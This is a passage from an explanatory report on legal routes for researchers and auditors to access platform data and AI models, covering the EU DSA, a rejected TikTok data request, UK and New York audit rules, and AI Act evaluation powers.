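A disputed request takes about 20 weeks, made up of 80 working days (16 weeks) and the two 15-day stages, even if everybody meets the deadlines and there is no mediation. That is too slow for a study that has to influence an election campaign already under way, though it may not matter for research on long-term harm.

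A regulator can set better conditions for access than a platform would offer. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), commercial concerns can justify delivering the data more securely but don't automatically justify refusing it. Platforms also shouldn't restrict the researcher's software or require deletion unless the regulator has said so. If a third party ran the secure environment, the platform might not be able to watch the analysis.

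The platform still learns the question in advance, because the regulator has to describe which data it wants and why. The portal then publishes an overview of the request. An auditor who fears that the platform will alter its records therefore needs independent data to check them against. Article 40(4) also covers only data, so researchers cannot use it to make a platform run a new experiment.

### A rejected application

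In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe what happened to their own request. After Romania's 2024 presidential election, they wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair advantage. Their team had two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities.

The applicants asked for public posts that TikTok's research API had failed to deliver and for some internal material: user reports, TikTok's moderator guidelines, and records of videos shared outside the app. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's rejection on 19 February 2026.

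They had failed five of the seven criteria. The regulator decided that they had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers;
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential;
- justified the data and the periods they asked for;
- explained what they could publish without harming people's privacy.

Some of this was easy to fix. The team worked full-time at universities but had submitted proof in a language that is not official in Ireland. They had also applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the decision, but only Irish law applied.

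The requirement to justify the data is harder to meet, because researchers have never seen the records they are requesting. The catalogues are supposed to help, but they were still "highly superficial" in September 2026, according to Bruns's report on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Goanta and Iamnitchi don't mainly blame the regulator. They had applied before it published its guidance, partly to test the system, and had written the application as if they were asking for a research grant. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff from the start, which will be easier at a large university than at a small one. They also accept that access to such sensitive data should be hard to get. But strict confidentiality may prevent peer reviewers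 from checking the results, a problem that also limits outside checks on Meta's 2020 experiments.

### No approvals by September 2026

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most of these concerned social media platforms. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access, but that regulators were getting closer after a difficult start. In mid-September, Bruns reported that regulators had still not approved any applications.

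One cause is that much of the work falls on Ireland, where many American technology companies have their EU headquarters. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was in charge of decisions for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Regulators also go through several rounds of questions with applicants, and a study comparing Instagram with TikTok needs a separate application for each.

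Another likely cause is legal risk. A regulator that approves a request is ordering a company to hand over private data, and the company can challenge the order in court. If the first order failed there, it could set back every later request. Caution may therefore be sensible, but it hurts researchers whose funding or employment contracts run out while they wait. The Irish regulator can also end access after granting it, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

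After eleven months, the scheme had produced no audits, and nobody could yet say how platforms would respond to a formal request. Eleven months is too short a time to call it a failure.

### Regulators' powers and paid auditors

Regulators can get more information than researchers because they don't have to go through this procedure. Under Article 40(3), a platform must explain to them how it designed and tested its algorithms. The Commission can also demand documents and inspect a company's offices. In January 2025, the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes to it. Bekavac and Mayer could not find this information in X's published code.

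A recent case against Meta shows how an investigation can go beyond what outsiders see. Meta had repeatedly removed scam adverts from the search results that Japanese regulators used to judge it. The European Commission combined public evidence and complaints with Meta's answers to its questions, so it didn't have to rely on searches that Meta could clean up. On 3 December 2026, it provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect its users in the EU from scam adverts. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive adverts that people had seen billions of times. Meta can still contest the finding.

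The public usually has to trust a regulator's account of what the documents contain. The Commission didn't publish its 181-page decision on X until May 2026, five months after the fine, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). A committee of the US House of Representatives had released a version in January to support its claim that the EU was censoring Americans. A regulator may also have political reasons to pursue one company and not another, and outsiders can't check its conclusions without the evidence.

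The yearly audits under Article 37 give private firms similar legal backing. A platform has to give its auditor access to the data and premises the audit requires. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous year. After ten years in a row with the same auditor, the platform has to switch to another.

But the platform chooses its auditor. Bekavac and Palmieri write that auditors have mostly just checked procedures. For example, an auditor might confirm that a platform has a process for assessing risks to elections without measuring whether its feed favours a party. Only one audit report in the first year was critical. It was about X, which then hired a different auditor. X may have wanted a more lenient auditor, or it may have had other reasons.

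### Britain and New York

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives access mainly to the regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom can demand information and can require a company to run a test of its algorithms while officials watch. In principle, it could have a platform put posts about self-harm through its ranking system and see which ones the system promotes to children. It can also require an expert report on a company at the company's expense. Ofcom chooses or approves the expert, so the company can't seek out a lenient one, as it can under Article 37.

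The High Court upheld Ofcom's information powers in October 2026, but they are harder to use against a provider with no presence in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests, though such a fine may be hard to collect.

These powers do little for independent researchers. An expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that these researchers still face significant barriers to data on subjects such as children's wellbeing (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Since 2025, ministers have had the power to make regulations giving researchers a right of access.

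New York City requires audits but leaves most decisions to employers. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations such as Black women. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio that shows a large disparity and keep using the tool.

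Compliance is hard to measure. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. To illustrate with invented numbers, 18 audits would mean 60% compliance if 30 of the employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. An outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth, because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may not need one.

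The city's own checks seem to have missed violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Even a published audit may reveal little about a particular employer, because the rules sometimes let an employer rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool. Pooling can hide large gaps in individual jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

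### Advanced AI models

The laws on advanced AI models give outside auditors even less. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model and, in some cases, evaluate the model. It can request access through an API or by other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. They give academic and campaign groups no right to test a model unless the AI Office appoints them.

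A voluntary EU code of practice goes somewhat further. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can make exceptions, for instance if they can't find a qualified evaluator or if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly audits.

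No US federal statute gives outside auditors a right to examine AI models. The government's own testing institute began working with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements in 2024. The long-term access that METR and other embedded evaluators now have is also voluntary.

### Has compulsion led to deeper access?

So far, outsiders have got their deepest access from willing providers. Meta altered the feeds of thousands of people for academics, pymetrics opened its source code, and OpenAI let investigators read its agents' transcripts. No researcher is known to have obtained anything comparable through Article 40(4). Among cases where the law required access, Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model comes closest, but no other public body the journalists approached handed over a model.

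This comparison is biased against the law, because the providers that agree to an audit are probably those with the least to fear from it. An unwilling provider such as X is a better test. X ended free access for academics in 2023 and gave almost nothing to researchers who applied under the DSA. After being fined, it has promised to provide free data and end its contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers. The promised access is shallower than what Meta gave its partners in 2020, but far greater than what X offered before.

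The threat of enforcement may also explain some access that looks voluntary. Meta added posts from smaller Instagram accounts to its research library in November 2024 and again a year later. Both changes came after the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and the second also followed the Commission's provisional finding on researcher access in October 2025. The timing is consistent with a response to legal pressure, though Meta may have planned the changes anyway.

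Tech Policy Press' *X's Data Access Remedies* argues that researchers can't depend on goodwill. Twitter once gave academics free access, so the article goes too far in claiming that no platform has ever volunteered this kind of access. But Twitter's new owner could end that programme whenever he wanted, whereas X would now risk another fine for cutting off access.

A law can't easily compel a platform to be candid. It can answer every question from a regulator without mentioning a dataset that nobody has asked about, so the regulator, like Meta's academic partners in 2020, has to know what to ask for.
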